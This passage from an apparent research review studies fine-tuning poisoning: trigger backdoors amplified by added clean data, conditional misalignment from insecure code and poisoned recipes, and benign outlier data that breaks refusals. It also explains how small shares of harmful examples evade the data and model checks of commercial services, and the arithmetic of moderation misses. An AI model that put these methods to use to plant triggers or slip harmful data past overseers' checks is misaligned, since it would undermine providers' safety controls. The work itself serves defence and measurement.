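Subliminal learning isn't necessary for the effect. Another experiment used 600 poisoned examples, meaning bad examples that carry the trigger. In these, requests for a bird species were answered with names that have been out of use since the 19th century. Models trained on these examples alone rarely sounded like someone from that period when asked about other subjects. After the team added 20,000 examples with current bird names, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. The true figure is probably lower, because the automatic judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from a different model that the judge had counted and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

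The team also fine-tuned a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The training data contained 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and were all labelled 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was added to images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the trained network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

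Every classifier run had 1,500 updates, so longer training can't explain the rise. The network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean images and about 8 times with them. As with reward hacking, the effect grew even though there were fewer exposures.

### A regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Their model has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. The two always appear together in the poisoned examples, so either could account for the trait. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which is evidence that the trigger is responsible.

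Let *b*_task and *b*_trig be the parts of the trait that the fitted model attributes to each feature, on a scale where the full trait is 1. Leaving out random noise, the regression minimises

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *n_p* is the number of poisoned examples, and *n_c* is the number of clean ones.
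- *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones.
- *a* is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, and *c* is the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. Both are in units of examples.

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. Clean examples increase the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, just as a larger *a* would. The team assumes that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task shapes the whole request and answer while the trigger is only a name, so a small change in how the model treats the task is enough to fit the data.

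Setting the derivatives to zero gives *b*_task = *b*_trig × *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*). Substituting this back gives *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

The paper's illustrative constants are *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, *L* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task (*q* = 1), the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and *L* rises to 0.76. Other values of *q* and *n_p* give different results:

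| Clean examples | 5,000 poisoned, *q* = 1 | 5,000 poisoned, *q* = 0.01 | 500 poisoned, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Without clean data, the model attributes 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the trigger. Answering an ordinary question doesn't involve listing numbers, so the German never appears. Adding completely unrelated data (*q* = 0), in any amount, leaves *L* at 0.03. With only 500 poisoned examples, *L* can't rise above 0.25. The team didn't fit the constants to its results, so these values show only the shape of the effect, not how often a model will answer in German.

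Measurements of the model's internal activity support this account. The team measured how far fine-tuning shifted that activity in the same direction as an instruction to speak German, which itself causes a shift of 736. A model trained only on trigger lists shifted by 100 when the prompt contained the trigger name and by 51 when it contained another name. A model trained on the mixture shifted by 600 with the trigger name, while its shift with other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. The first model had apparently learned a weak tendency to speak German whichever name appeared, while the second had learned a strong tendency limited to the trigger name. Each of these measurements comes from a single trained model.

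The regression leaves some results unexplained. It implies that poisoned examples never work alone, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more trigger lists without any clean data. The regression doesn't model batches, so it can't explain why extra clean data weakened the effect of 500 trigger lists. It also predicts that more data of both kinds strengthens the behaviour, but in a related experiment with lists written by a misaligned model, training on 4,743 trigger lists and 95,257 clean ones led to misaligned answers 70% of the time. Training on 150,000 of each led to only 26%.

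The results also depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gemma learned to answer in German with AdamW, a common optimiser, but never with plain gradient descent. All the language results come from two small open models, and the team hasn't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger ones.

### The same bad data with and without a trigger

Homeopathic learning requires a trigger in the poisoned examples that is absent from the clean ones. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in every version, including those where it had been above 90%.

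In another experiment, the bad data worked by itself. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, with or without a trigger in the system prompt. The benign data was general instructions from Dolly, answered by the original model.

| Risky advice | Trigger | Benign examples | Misaligned, trigger present | Misaligned, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | 0 | – | 19.0–25.0% |
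| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Request to act maliciously | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | Meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | At most 3.6% |

The original model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. When training used no trigger, adding benign data brought the rate back to about that level, even though training still included all 1,500 pieces of bad advice. When training used a trigger, the benign data lowered the rate only for prompts without the trigger. The request to act maliciously may itself have encouraged bad answers, but the meaningless tag had a similar effect. This experiment does not show homeopathic learning, because the bad advice was already effective without benign data.

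The second row is good evidence that dilution can reduce broad misalignment. But the test questions weren't designed to resemble the bad advice, and a model can look safe on ordinary questions while misbehaving on questions that resemble its training data.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found this problem in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) with their mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The code looked different from the conversations, and this difference acted as a trigger, although nobody had added one. The newer GPT-4.1 was more affected than GPT-4o. At a 20% share of insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time under the coding prompt, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o. On ordinary questions, GPT-4.1's rate stayed below 2.1% at every share up to 90%, but with the coding prompt, misalignment was detectable at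 a 5% share.

Other coding cues also worked, including a note that the user was a professional programmer, though that note had a weaker effect. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write code would give it such cues all the time.

The same team also tested benign data that closely resembled the bad data. They fine-tuned the two models on recipes, with something poisonous in the fish and seafood recipes and nothing harmful in the others. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. However, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. The main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions for any mixture, but the appendix reports some for GPT-4.1 even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

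These rates are lower than those for insecure code, but the bad behaviour and the test questions also differ, so this comparison can't be used to tell whether similar benign data protects better than unrelated data. With both kinds of data, the models remained misaligned on some prompts.

Unlike in homeopathic learning, benign conversations weakened the effect on average. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, misalignment under the coding prompt rose slightly for GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1. On some questions, though, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share, and Dubiński and colleagues could rule out chance there because they had trained six models at each of the main shares. Insecure code causes broad misalignment without any benign data, so unlike reward hacking under an inoculation prompt, it doesn't need contrasting examples.

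In harmful examples that a customer collects by accident, the harmful request may also act as a trigger, because a model can easily tell harmful requests from ordinary ones. This is an inference from the regression account, which its authors haven't tested on plain harmful examples. Such examples are already very effective alone, so benign data can strengthen them much less.

### Dilution of examples with no harmful content

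The refusal-weakening examples in *Safety Offset Learning* have benign content. In the test with a fixed total of 1,000 examples, Jesson Wang and colleagues filled the rest of the dataset with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The results after 1,000 updates were:

| Share of refusal-weakening examples | Attack success | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
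| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

Training on Alpaca alone led to a success rate of 4% and a harmfulness score of 1.04, so the refusal-weakening examples added only a little harm by the end of training at shares up to 50%. At low and intermediate shares, harm sometimes rose during training and then partly receded. Above 70%, the increase in harm was large and lasting.

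Dilution was much less effective when the same team used chat summaries or mathematics problems as the benign data. At the same 50% share, the success rate was 86% with chat summaries and 81% with mathematics problems, compared with 15% with Alpaca. This may be because the test used 1,000 refusal-weakening examples instead of 500. The kind of benign data may also have mattered, since the refusal-weakening examples had come from Alpaca.

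If the second explanation is right, similar benign data preserved refusals in this experiment but strengthened misalignment in the reward-hacking one. The absence of a planted trigger might explain the difference. A run with 1,000 refusal-weakening examples and 1,000 Alpaca instructions would help separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the kind of benign data.

Even a very small share of examples can measurably damage safety if those examples have a strong enough effect. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, unusual examples that are especially bad for safety. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5 on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. Training on 100 random examples from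 Dolly raised the score to 1.21. Training on 100 selected outliers raised it to 3.71, about as high as the 3.55 measured after training on purely harmful examples.

Guan and colleagues then replaced 20 examples (1%) in a dataset of 2,000 Dolly examples with selected outliers and trained the model for one epoch. It became significantly more harmful than after training on random Dolly examples alone. They show the size of the increase only in a graph.

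Smaller batches led to more harm, probably because they mean more updates per epoch and each outlier makes up a larger part of its batch. The result was the opposite in the German experiment, where 500 trigger lists had no effect in small batches. Each list may have been too weak for the smaller batch size to make a difference. A provider therefore can't assume that either large or small batches are safer in general.

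The full Dolly dataset provides a check on the 1% result, since the 100 strongest outliers make up about 0.7% of its 14,624 examples after cleaning. Training on the whole dataset raised the harmfulness score to only 1.61, much less than training on the outliers alone did. Ordinary data can therefore substantially dilute the outliers' effect, although the training settings may also have contributed.

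Unrelated benign data was less effective when it came after the outliers. Guan and colleagues first trained on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions with answers. The final harmfulness score was between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate, compared with 1.31 for training on the clinical data alone. The second stage had only about 125 updates. Souly, Rando and colleagues almost completely removed triggered compliance with later benign training, but over about 3,100 updates.

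## Evidence from commercial fine-tuning services

Most of the experiments described so far used open models, where no company inspects the data. A company that sells fine-tuning can check for harm in the training data, in the finished model before the customer can use it, and in the requests and answers once the model is in use. OpenAI and Microsoft reject finished models that produce too much harmful output, but neither publishes its threshold.

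### What the four largest services check

| Service | Check on training data | Check on the finished model | Models customers can fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None mentioned in the 2026 guide | Tests in 13 categories | GPT-4.1 family, recent customers only |
| Microsoft Azure | Automatic screening | Simulated conversations | o4-mini; GPT-4o for existing customers until at least September 2026 |
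| Amazon Bedrock | Tests against Anthropic's terms | None described | Amazon's Nova models, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B |
| Google, formerly Vertex AI | None mentioned in the release notes | Optional, set up by the customer | Gemini 3.8 Flash |

According to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, the company tests the new model after each fine-tuning job in categories that include hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on committing illicit acts. If too many answers in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. The guide doesn't give the pass marks or the number of test prompts. It also doesn't mention a check on training data, although OpenAI had one in 2024 and may still use it.

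OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In July 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last customers will lose access to training on 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

The November 2025 version of Microsoft's page on its two checks covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. It does not give the severity at which training data fails or the number of examples needed for it to fail. If one severe example is enough, it would fail even a dataset of 100,000 examples. If the system requires a minimum number or averages over the file, a few harmful examples could get through.

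Customers had until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o on Azure. Microsoft promised them training until at least the end of September 2026 and use of their GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027. In April, Microsoft (2026) also made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, available in more regions. This method trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on target answers. The November 2025 page on safety checks doesn't cover o4-mini.

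Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through Bedrock. Customers can use supervised fine-tuning on Amazon's own Nova models (AWS News, *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, 2026). In August 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Nova 2 Lite and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, as available for that method. AWS opened fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to all customers in November 2024 (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024).

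Amazon discloses little about its checks on fine-tuning. The August 2026 version of AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message, produced by automated tests, for jobs whose materials may break Anthropic's licence terms. The page gives no threshold for this message and lists no similar one for Nova or any other model, though AWS may screen more than its error messages show. AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first generation of Nova models, leaves customers to evaluate the outputs and doesn't mention a check on fine-tuning data.

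AWS gives more detail about how it monitors models in use. In October 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* listed extra rules for some models. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exception for some customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged. These rules cover none of the three models on the reinforcement fine-tuning list, since gpt-oss-20B is exempt. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, classifiers may examine requests and answers for Nova Forge models that run on SageMaker, a separate AWS service.

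Google is expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI withdraws. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which cover the renamed Vertex AI, record the general release of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. The announcement mentions no safety check on the data or the finished model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists, as a preview, an option to have Google's evaluation service test a model after training. Customers can skip this test, so it doesn't work as a safety barrier. Google also monitors its models for abuse during use. Since 11 November 2026, businesses have been able to label each request with an anonymous user ID, so that Google can trace a violation to one end user instead of acting against the whole project.

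### Low-share datasets on OpenAI's service in 2024

Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's checks with the same mixtures they used on open models, each with 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. OpenAI hadn't published full details of its safeguards, so the team used its own runs and earlier research to work out which checks applied to each model.

| Model | Fine-tuning released | Checks | Result with 0.5% to 2% harmful examples |
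|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | None apparent | Learned moderate harmful behaviour |
| GPT-4 | November 2023, selected customers | Training data | Learned moderate harmful behaviour |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Training data and finished model | OpenAI disabled every model |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Training data and finished model | OpenAI disabled every model |

The data check on GPT-4 stopped none of these datasets. With the two newer models, the harmful examples again passed the data check, but the check on the finished model detected harmful behaviour. OpenAI blocked even a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 25 harmful examples mixed with 4,975 book passages. Bowen and colleagues couldn't score the models OpenAI had disabled, so they don't know how harmful those models had become.

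The team also submitted hostile commentary about a politician, mixed with the same book passages, and code with a backdoor. The full set of outcomes for the two newer models is less tidy than the results for harmful requests:

| Bad examples in the data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, 0% | Blocked after training | Passed |
| Harmful requests, 0.5% to 2% | Blocked after training | Blocked after training |
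| Political bias, 0% | Blocked after training | Blocked after training |
| Political bias, 0.5% to 1.5% | Blocked after training | Passed |
| Political bias, 2% | Blocked before training | Passed |
| Insecure code after a trigger, 0% to 2% | Passed | Passed |

The data check stopped only one of the 24 runs that included bad examples, and the same dataset passed when the team submitted it for GPT-4o.

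Bowen and colleagues think the few bad examples stayed below a threshold that OpenAI applied to the dataset as a whole. They suggest that a stricter threshold would have rejected many harmless datasets. The harmful requests were quite explicit (one asked how to break into a school), so a classifier could probably have recognised many of them individually. If the team is right about the threshold, a better classifier wouldn't have helped much unless OpenAI also allowed fewer flagged examples.

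### Why the check on the finished model caught more

A check on the finished model tests for the effect of harmful examples, so it doesn't require finding 25 of them among 5,000. That effect can be large even when the harmful share is small. The check can also detect harm from benign data, which a search for harmful examples would miss.

The GPT-4o results suggest that the check was responding to the harmful examples. Six runs used only book passages or book passages with political commentary, and GPT-4o passed in five of them. It failed in all four runs with harmful requests. If the harmful requests had made no difference and the true failure rate was about one in six, four failures in a row would happen about once in 1,300 tries. This rough calculation uses very few runs, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation.

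GPT-4o mini provides no such evidence, because OpenAI blocked it after both runs on book passages alone. The harmful examples therefore may not have caused the later blocks. The book passages could have weakened the model's refusals, as the Alpaca dataset did for other models in 2023, or the check could have raised a false alarm. GPT-4o passed the check after one of its two runs on book passages and failed it after the other, which suggests that similar benign data could fall on either side of the threshold.

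The check also missed other kinds of harm. GPT-4o passed after learning almost the maximum political bias on the team's scale. With a 2% share of harmful examples, GPT-4o mini passed after learning a moderate tendency to write insecure code when the trigger was present. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's 2026 guide clearly covers either behaviour, and a test for insecure code would have to include the trigger to find a backdoor.

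Bowen and colleagues later showed that a dataset with a small share of harmful examples could pass the two checks OpenAI used at the time. Passing both checks therefore did not guarantee that a model would refuse harmful requests.

Screening the data costs less than training a model and can, in principle, identify the examples a customer should remove. Testing the trained model measures the damage directly, but only after the provider has paid for the training. Microsoft doesn't charge customers for jobs that fail either check. Its error messages give only the category of harm, so a customer who had collected 25 violent examples by accident would still have to search the whole file for them.

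### Tests and changes since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 runs using GPT-4.1, Nova or Gemini. Souly, Rando and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2025, but they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI apparently did not check GPT-3.5 Turbo models after fine-tuning, so these results are weak evidence about today's safeguards.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, gave an AI agent the training data and the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. The agent could both inspect the data and test the result. It then rated the risk of the job, so a provider could act before the customer deployed the model.

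OpenAI's own check has changed, or at least behaved differently, since 2024. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed, with the same random seed and settings, and that model failed too. The data was probably harmless, since the examples paired questions about analysing data with plans for answering them. According to a reply, OpenAI released an update to prevent the problem from recurring and expected new jobs to work.

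This is one customer's account, and it doesn't explain what went wrong, but it suggests that the same data can pass in one month and fail in another. Researchers who test a commercial service are therefore measuring its safeguards on a particular date, and readers can't assume that a dataset blocked or accepted in 2024 would get the same result now.

The 2024 results are also hard to compare with others, because Bowen and colleagues set the number of epochs and left every other setting on OpenAI's undisclosed defaults. If GPT-4 became more or less harmful than an open model trained on the same file, the cause could be the model or a setting such as the learning rate, which had a large effect in the later GPT-3.5 experiments.

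Bowen and colleagues report a single outcome for each combination of model, dataset and share of harmful examples. More runs would show how often the checks give different results on similar data, but researchers can repeat the runs on the service the team tested only until OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027.

### How often customers submit harmful data

None of these runs shows how common harmful examples are in customers' files. Microsoft reports that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it gives no figures for rejected jobs. According to its page on safety checks, Microsoft doesn't store training data as part of these checks and keeps only the verdict on whether a customer can deploy the model. It may therefore be unable to count the harmful examples in past submissions.

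Accidents are especially hard to study because the customer may never notice them. In *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer had run every prompt in a dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool before training, but the fine-tuned model still sometimes produced violent or discriminatory language. The developer suspected that the tool had missed a lot of abusive material, but hadn't confirmed it. The tool screened the prompts, so harmful answers could have remained in the dataset. Benign fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's safety training.

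Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common than deliberate attacks, but no provider has published data confirming this. A provider could have people review the data from a random sample of fine-tuning jobs, with the customers' permission, and publish how many files contained a harmful example. It could also report how many of those files its checks had rejected, and how many harmless files they had rejected.

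## Calculating what sampling and per-example moderation miss

A provider can check a customer's file for harmful examples by having a person read part of it or by running a classifier over all of it. Both methods miss some harmful examples, and we can estimate roughly how many with elementary probability.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a file has *N* examples, *K* of them harmful, and a reviewer reads *m* examples chosen at random. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every harmful example. The number of possible samples is C(*N*, *m*), the number of ways to choose *m* items from *N*, and C(*N* − *K*, *m*) of those samples contain only benign examples. The chance of finding at least one harmful example is therefore

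$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{m}}{\binom{N}{m}} \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{m}$$

The approximation gives every draw the same chance, *K*/*N*, of picking a harmful example. It works well when the sample is a small part of the file.

The smallest share of harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues tested was 25 in 5,000. A reviewer who reads 100 examples from such a file has a 40% chance of finding a harmful one. For a reviewer who reads 1,000 examples from a file with 50 harmful ones among 100,000, the chance is about 39%. The chances are nearly equal because each sample contains half a harmful example on average.

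To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of detection, set the probability of missing everything to 5%. With *p* for the harmful share, (1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.05, so

$$m=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. A harmful share of 0.05% requires a sample of about 6,000 examples. At half a minute per example, that is 50 hours of reading.

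By the same rule, if a reviewer reads a sample of 1,000 examples and finds none harmful, the provider can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below 0.3%. A file of 100,000 examples could still contain almost 300 harmful ones.

The amount of reading also grows with the file when the number of harmful examples stays the same. About 20 triggered examples were enough to make Llama comply with roughly half of triggered harmful requests, almost regardless of how much benign data surrounded them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20, a reviewer would have to read about 14% of the file:

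| Dataset size | Harmful share | Examples to read | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 138 | about 1 hour |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1,390 | about 12 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | 13,910 | about 116 hours |

(The 3/*p* rule gives slightly higher numbers because it doesn't account for the reviewer never reading the same example twice.) For this kind of behaviour, extra benign data makes harmful examples much harder to find but only a little less effective.

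Reviewers can overlook harmful examples in the sample they read. If a reviewer recognises each one with probability *r*, independently of the others, *rp* replaces the share *p* in these formulas. With *r* = 0.8, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 harmful examples in the larger file falls from 39% to 33%, and the sample needed for a 95% chance rises from about 6,000 examples to 7,500.

That correction is too small when the reviewer's mistakes have a common cause. A reviewer with no medical training might accept every piece of subtly dangerous medical advice in a file, and reading more of it wouldn't help. If there is a 20% chance that the reviewer fails to recognise the kind of harm in the file, the chance of detection can't exceed 80%, even if the reviewer reads every example.

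The sample also has to be random. If 100,000 examples come from 100 sources of equal size, and all 50 harmful examples come from one of them, a reviewer who reads 10 whole sources has a 10% chance of reading the bad one. A reviewer who reads the same number of examples, 10,000, at random from the whole file has a 99.5% chance of finding a harmful example.

A reviewer who samples the file and finds one harmful example among 1,000 still doesn't know where the other 49 are, so the provider must either reject the file or check all of it.

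### Moderating every example

In per-example moderation, a classifier labels each training example as acceptable or harmful. Its catch rate *c* is the share of harmful examples that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of benign ones that it wrongly flags. On average, it produces *cK* true flags and *f*(*N* − *K*) false ones, and it misses (1 − *c*)*K* harmful examples. The precision of the flags is the share of them that are correct:

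$$\text{precision}=\frac{cK}{cK+f(N-K)}$$

A classifier with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate sounds good. On 100,000 examples, its average results would be:

| Harmful examples in the file | True flags | False flags | Precision | Harmful examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22.5 | 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 100 |

With 100 harmful examples, more than nine out of ten flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of benign examples, because there are 999 times as many benign examples as harmful ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) includes the same calculation for a hypothetical defence against deception, with 90 true flags and 999 false ones. In that calculation, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

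Test results often hide this problem because many test sets are about half harmful. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial moderation service, therefore also calculates precision for text that is only 1%, 5% or 10% harmful. It uses the pessimistic end of each error rate's confidence interval, which matters when a test finds no false alarms. By the rule for clean samples, a classifier that flags none of 300 benign texts could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean about 1,000 false flags in a file of 100,000 texts.

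With false flags, the customer loses data or the provider loses time, but the model doesn't become less safe. Safety depends on the harmful examples that remain. Their number, (1 − *c*)*K*, doesn't depend on the size of the file, and a classifier with a fixed catch rate always leaves the same fraction of them. If the damage depends on count, the Llama results suggest that 10 triggered examples would rarely work and 100 would work most of the time. To reduce 1,000 harmful examples to 10, the classifier would need to catch 99% of them.

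If the damage depends on the share of harmful examples, filtering looks better. In the file with 1,000 harmful examples, it cuts the share from 1% to about 0.1%, and a provider might reasonably call the remaining examples negligible. How good a classifier has to be therefore depends on whether count or share determines the damage, which is uncertain.

Moderation that catches 90% of harmful examples will also probably miss at least one in a file that contains only 25. The chance of catching all 25 is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

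One response to low precision is to check the flagged examples again. At half a minute each, a person could check the 1,089 flags in the file with 100 harmful examples in about nine hours, while checking the whole file would take more than 800 hours. The second check can also be automatic. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a two-stage system for moderating sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers with high catch rates select content for a slower reasoning model to review.

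A second check removes false flags, but it can also clear harmful examples by mistake. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. Of the 1,089 flags, 81 true ones and about 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to 45%. But the file keeps 19 harmful examples instead of 10. The first stage needs a high catch rate because the second checks only what the first flagged.

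### Deleting examples or rejecting the file

A provider could delete the flagged examples and train on the rest. It could instead reject any file with a flag, or only files in which the flagged share exceeds some limit. With the same classifier as before and a limit of 2%, the typical outcomes are:

| File | Delete flagged examples | Reject on any flag | Reject above 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
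| 5,000 examples, none harmful | Customer loses 50 benign examples | Rejected | Accepted |
| 5,000 examples, 25 harmful | 2 or 3 harmful left | Rejected | Accepted with all 25 |
| 5,000 examples, 100 harmful | 10 harmful left | Rejected | Rejected |
| 100,000 examples, 1,000 harmful | 100 harmful left | Rejected | Accepted with all 1,000 |

Rejecting a file if any example is flagged is safe but unusable, because it rejects nearly every large file, including benign ones. If *f* is the false-alarm rate per example, the chance that a wholly benign file of *N* examples has at least one flag is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this is 99.3% for 5,000 examples and about 5% for 50, the number OpenAI recommends customers start with.

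The classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 examples to wrongly reject no more than 5% of benign 5,000-example files. Showing that its rate is that low would require testing it on about 300,000 benign examples without a false alarm.

A limit on the flagged share avoids most of these rejections. The expected flagged share is

$$cp+f(1-p)=f+(c-f)\,p$$

With these rates, it reaches 2% when the harmful share *p* is about 1.1%. That allows about 56 harmful examples in a file of 5,000 but more than 1,100 in a file of 100,000, so the rule protects large files poorly if the damage depends on the number of harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI used a limit of this kind in 2024.

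A stricter limit for large files would help less than it seems to. In a file of any size, 25 harmful examples add about 22 flags, but the number of false flags varies more in larger files. Files with 5,000 examples average 50 false flags, and that number typically varies by about 7, so 22 extra flags are noticeable. Files with 100,000 examples average 1,000 false flags, and that number typically varies by about 31, so 22 extra flags are within the normal variation.

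The provider would also need to know the false-alarm rate for that customer's data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested the moderation method HERALD with four underlying models. It wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of the instructions in Alpaca but none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 2% limit would therefore reject Alpaca almost every time. If HERALD caught 90% of harmful examples, a file of 5,000 mostly mathematical examples could contain about 110 harmful ones before it reached the same limit.

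On these figures, deletion is the best of the three rules for a provider concerned about the number of harmful examples. It removes most of them from files of any size, and a benign customer loses only about 1% of the data. But the deleted examples may be the ones the customer needs most, such as questions about overdoses in a poison-control dataset. Deletion also does nothing about a customer who planted the harmful examples. A provider can combine the rules by deleting flagged examples and having a person review any file with an unusual number of them.

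### Published error rates

The 90% and 1% rates were assumptions. Researchers have published measured rates for many guards, the classifiers that companies use to moderate user prompts and model responses, and few guards achieve both rates at once.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the audit tool of the same name, tested 18 guards in English and Chinese. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance of errors when judging answers, missing 10.60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 14.76% of safe ones. Guards did better on requests alone, where the best-balanced guard missed 9.58% of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Training examples contain answers as well as requests, so the figures for answers are probably more relevant.

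In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the larger of two versions of a new guard model missed 9.6% of harmful items in English, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Llama Guard 4 did worse on answers in Meta's own tests, according to the model card on NVIDIA's site. It missed 31% of unsafe answers in English, with a false-alarm rate of 11%, and 57% in seven other languages, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

A guard usually produces a score, and the operator flags everything above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the catch rate, sometimes sharply. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard that reasons before it decides. At its normal threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text with a false-alarm rate of 15.3%. When they raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, it caught 13.8%.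 A version that answered without reasoning caught 40.0% at the same 1% rate.

The reasoning made the guard overconfident, and a Llama model without this fine-tuning had the same problem. It initially gave one harmless text a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% by the end of its reasoning. No threshold can separate wrong verdicts from correct ones when both score equally high.

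*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar gap between two guards with nearly equal F1 scores, which combine precision and catch rate. LeanGuard, a small guard, scored 82.9, and a reasoning guard scored about 82.1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful text and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. A provider choosing a guard for very large files should compare catch rates at a low false-alarm rate instead of F1.

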